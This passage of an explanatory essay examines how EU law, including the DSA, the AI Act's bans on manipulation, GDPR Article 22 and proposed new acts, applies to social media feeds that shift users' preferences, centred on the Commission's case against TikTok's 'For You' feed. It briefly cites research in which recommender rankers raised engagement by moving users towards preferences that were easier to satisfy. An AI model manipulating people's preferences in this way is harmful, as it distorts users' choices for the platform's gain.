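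An unprofiled feed can use popularity instead of followed accounts. TikTok's shows videos that are popular where the user lives and around the world. It doesn't use the user's own history, but personalised recommendations still influence it, since videos often become popular because personalised feeds show them to other people.

Nobody outside the platforms knows how many people use these options. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research on questions including how often users switch to a feed without profiling.

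### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has also challenged the design of profiled feeds, though its findings on this are not final. In February 2026, it issued preliminary findings about TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and its highly personalised recommender (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In July, it criticised Meta for failing to assess how similar features of Facebook and Instagram, including personalised recommendations, contribute to compulsive use.

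The Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November on TikTok's "For You" feed are the closest any regulator has come to addressing the feedback loop. The Commission considers that TikTok failed to assess properly how the feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, as Article 34 requires, and to take effective measures under Article 35. In the press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), it objects that the system treats repeated viewing of potentially triggering videos as "positive signs of interest". A reviewer makes much the same mistake by treating 481 clicks on topic A as proof of a preference.

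EU officials told reporters that they had deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day". One such video looks harmless, but they said that hundreds could damage a young person's well-being (Martin 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). This argument faces a problem under GDPR Article 22 because each page of recommendations may be a separate decision, whereas the Commission can assess the risk of the whole sequence under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act.

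The Commission obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. One official said the Commission didn't need the exact algorithm for its tests. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the evidence. TikTok can examine that evidence and has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

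TikTok may hold better evidence than the Commission could collect. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, of a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok did not give this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok assigned users at random, comparing the group with other users would show the average effect of those changes. The review also raises the question of why TikTok left so many people without them.

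The Commission thinks that TikTok's methods for varying the feed are ineffective, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that "not interested" stops working after a while. It wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This would help a user who likes A and B equally and can say so, if the ranker gives the statement enough weight, but it would not help a teenager who asks for more dieting videos, so TikTok would also need other protections.

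If the Commission confirms the breach, it can order changes and fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It could also accept binding commitments from TikTok and close the case. The outcome matters to other large platforms because Articles 34 and 35 apply to their feeds too. But a decision about one company wouldn't specify exactly how the others should build a ranker. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) argues for general binding rules, and this limitation supports that argument.

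### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some uses of AI altogether. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, concerns manipulation. Someone who wanted to show that a feed breaches it would have to establish five things:

1. A company has placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
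3. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The result is significant harm to that person or others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

A ranker that learns from data easily meets the first condition. The second is the main obstacle. People can see the posts in their feed and generally know that the platform selects them. Showing someone what they are likely to click is also not obviously deceptive. Under recital 29 of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative.

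The word "purposefully" creates a further difficulty, because no part of a formula like X's is designed to change anyone's preferences. This isn't a complete defence, since Recital 29 says that the company need not have intended the harm, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques that nobody programmed. The best candidate for the prohibition would be a ranker like those simulated by Carroll and colleagues, which increased engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, but someone would have to find one in real use.

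The third condition fits preference shifts poorly. A user who has come to prefer topic A may choose it with full knowledge of the alternatives. The ban protects people's ability to decide in line with their preferences, but a feed can change those preferences without impairing that ability.

The nurse on the job board has a better argument on this point. Someone who takes a lower-paid job because the board rarely showed them better-paid ones has decided without important information and lost money. But the board probably didn't manipulate the nurse, because it only followed their early clicks. It might be manipulation if the board buried the better-paid posts because other employers had paid it to.

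Article 5(1)(b) is more promising for the 14-year-old shown dieting videos. It prohibits AI systems that distort behaviour and cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, and Recital 29 expressly includes harm that builds up over time. A regulator would still have to show that the feed exploits the teenager's age rather than treating teenagers and adults alike.

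In 2023, the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to classify the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk, which would have brought duties such as risk management and human oversight. The final Act does not classify these recommenders as high-risk, but it does classify systems for placing targeted job adverts that way.

### New rules in preparation

The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law on deceptive design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text, so the Act doesn't yet create any rights or duties. As consumer law, it could cover services outside the DSA's definition of a platform, such as the music app.

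A proposal for children, the KIDS Act, is further along. The Commission introduced it in September 2026, and it would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. According to Martin, officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The word "solely" could weaken it considerably. In the earlier example, a ranker that gave a user's stated preferences a weight of one fifth no longer relied solely on clicks, but it still showed them 89% A.

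### How these rules compare with Article 22

| Rule | Who can act | What they must prove | Do cumulative effects count? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Users, organisations acting for them, data protection authorities | A solely automated decision that significantly affects a person | Only if a court treats many rankings as one decision | Human review and a new decision, orders, fines, compensation |
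| DSA Articles 25, 27 and 38 | Regulators, and users or organisations in court | A misleading interface, or a missing or hidden option | Nobody needs to prove an effect on tastes | A working choice of feeds, fines |
| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | The Commission | Poor assessment or reduction of a systemic risk | Yes | Changes for all users, fines |
| AI Act Article 5(1)(a) | Public authorities, including after a complaint | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision and significant harm | Probably, if they lead to such a decision | An end to the practice, fines |

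Users therefore can't easily enforce the rule that best fits the feedback loop. They can complain to their national DSA regulator, but the Commission decides whether to pursue a very large platform under Articles 34 and 35. Such cases also take a lot of preparation. According to Martin, Commission officials said they had spent two and a half years developing their investigative tools. Bits of Freedom needed nothing comparable for its simpler claim, because a judge can check within minutes whether an app remembers a setting.

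Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for loss caused by a breach of the Act. In principle, a platform's failure to reduce a systemic risk could be such a breach. But a user who claimed that the failure had changed their tastes would have to prove both the change and its cause, as they would under the GDPR. The DSA's easier standard of proof therefore helps the Commission more than it helps the user.

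Unlike the other rules, Article 22 gives individuals the right to have a person at the platform consider their case. A redesign that lowers the average risk may not help a user whose profile is wrong, but it can protect users who are happy with how a feed has changed them and would never ask for a review.

The DSA could also help users get evidence for Article 22 claims. Its Article 40 lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. Researchers could use logs of what a platform showed its users and what they later chose to find out whether a ranking policy shifts preferences on average, and a user could cite the results.
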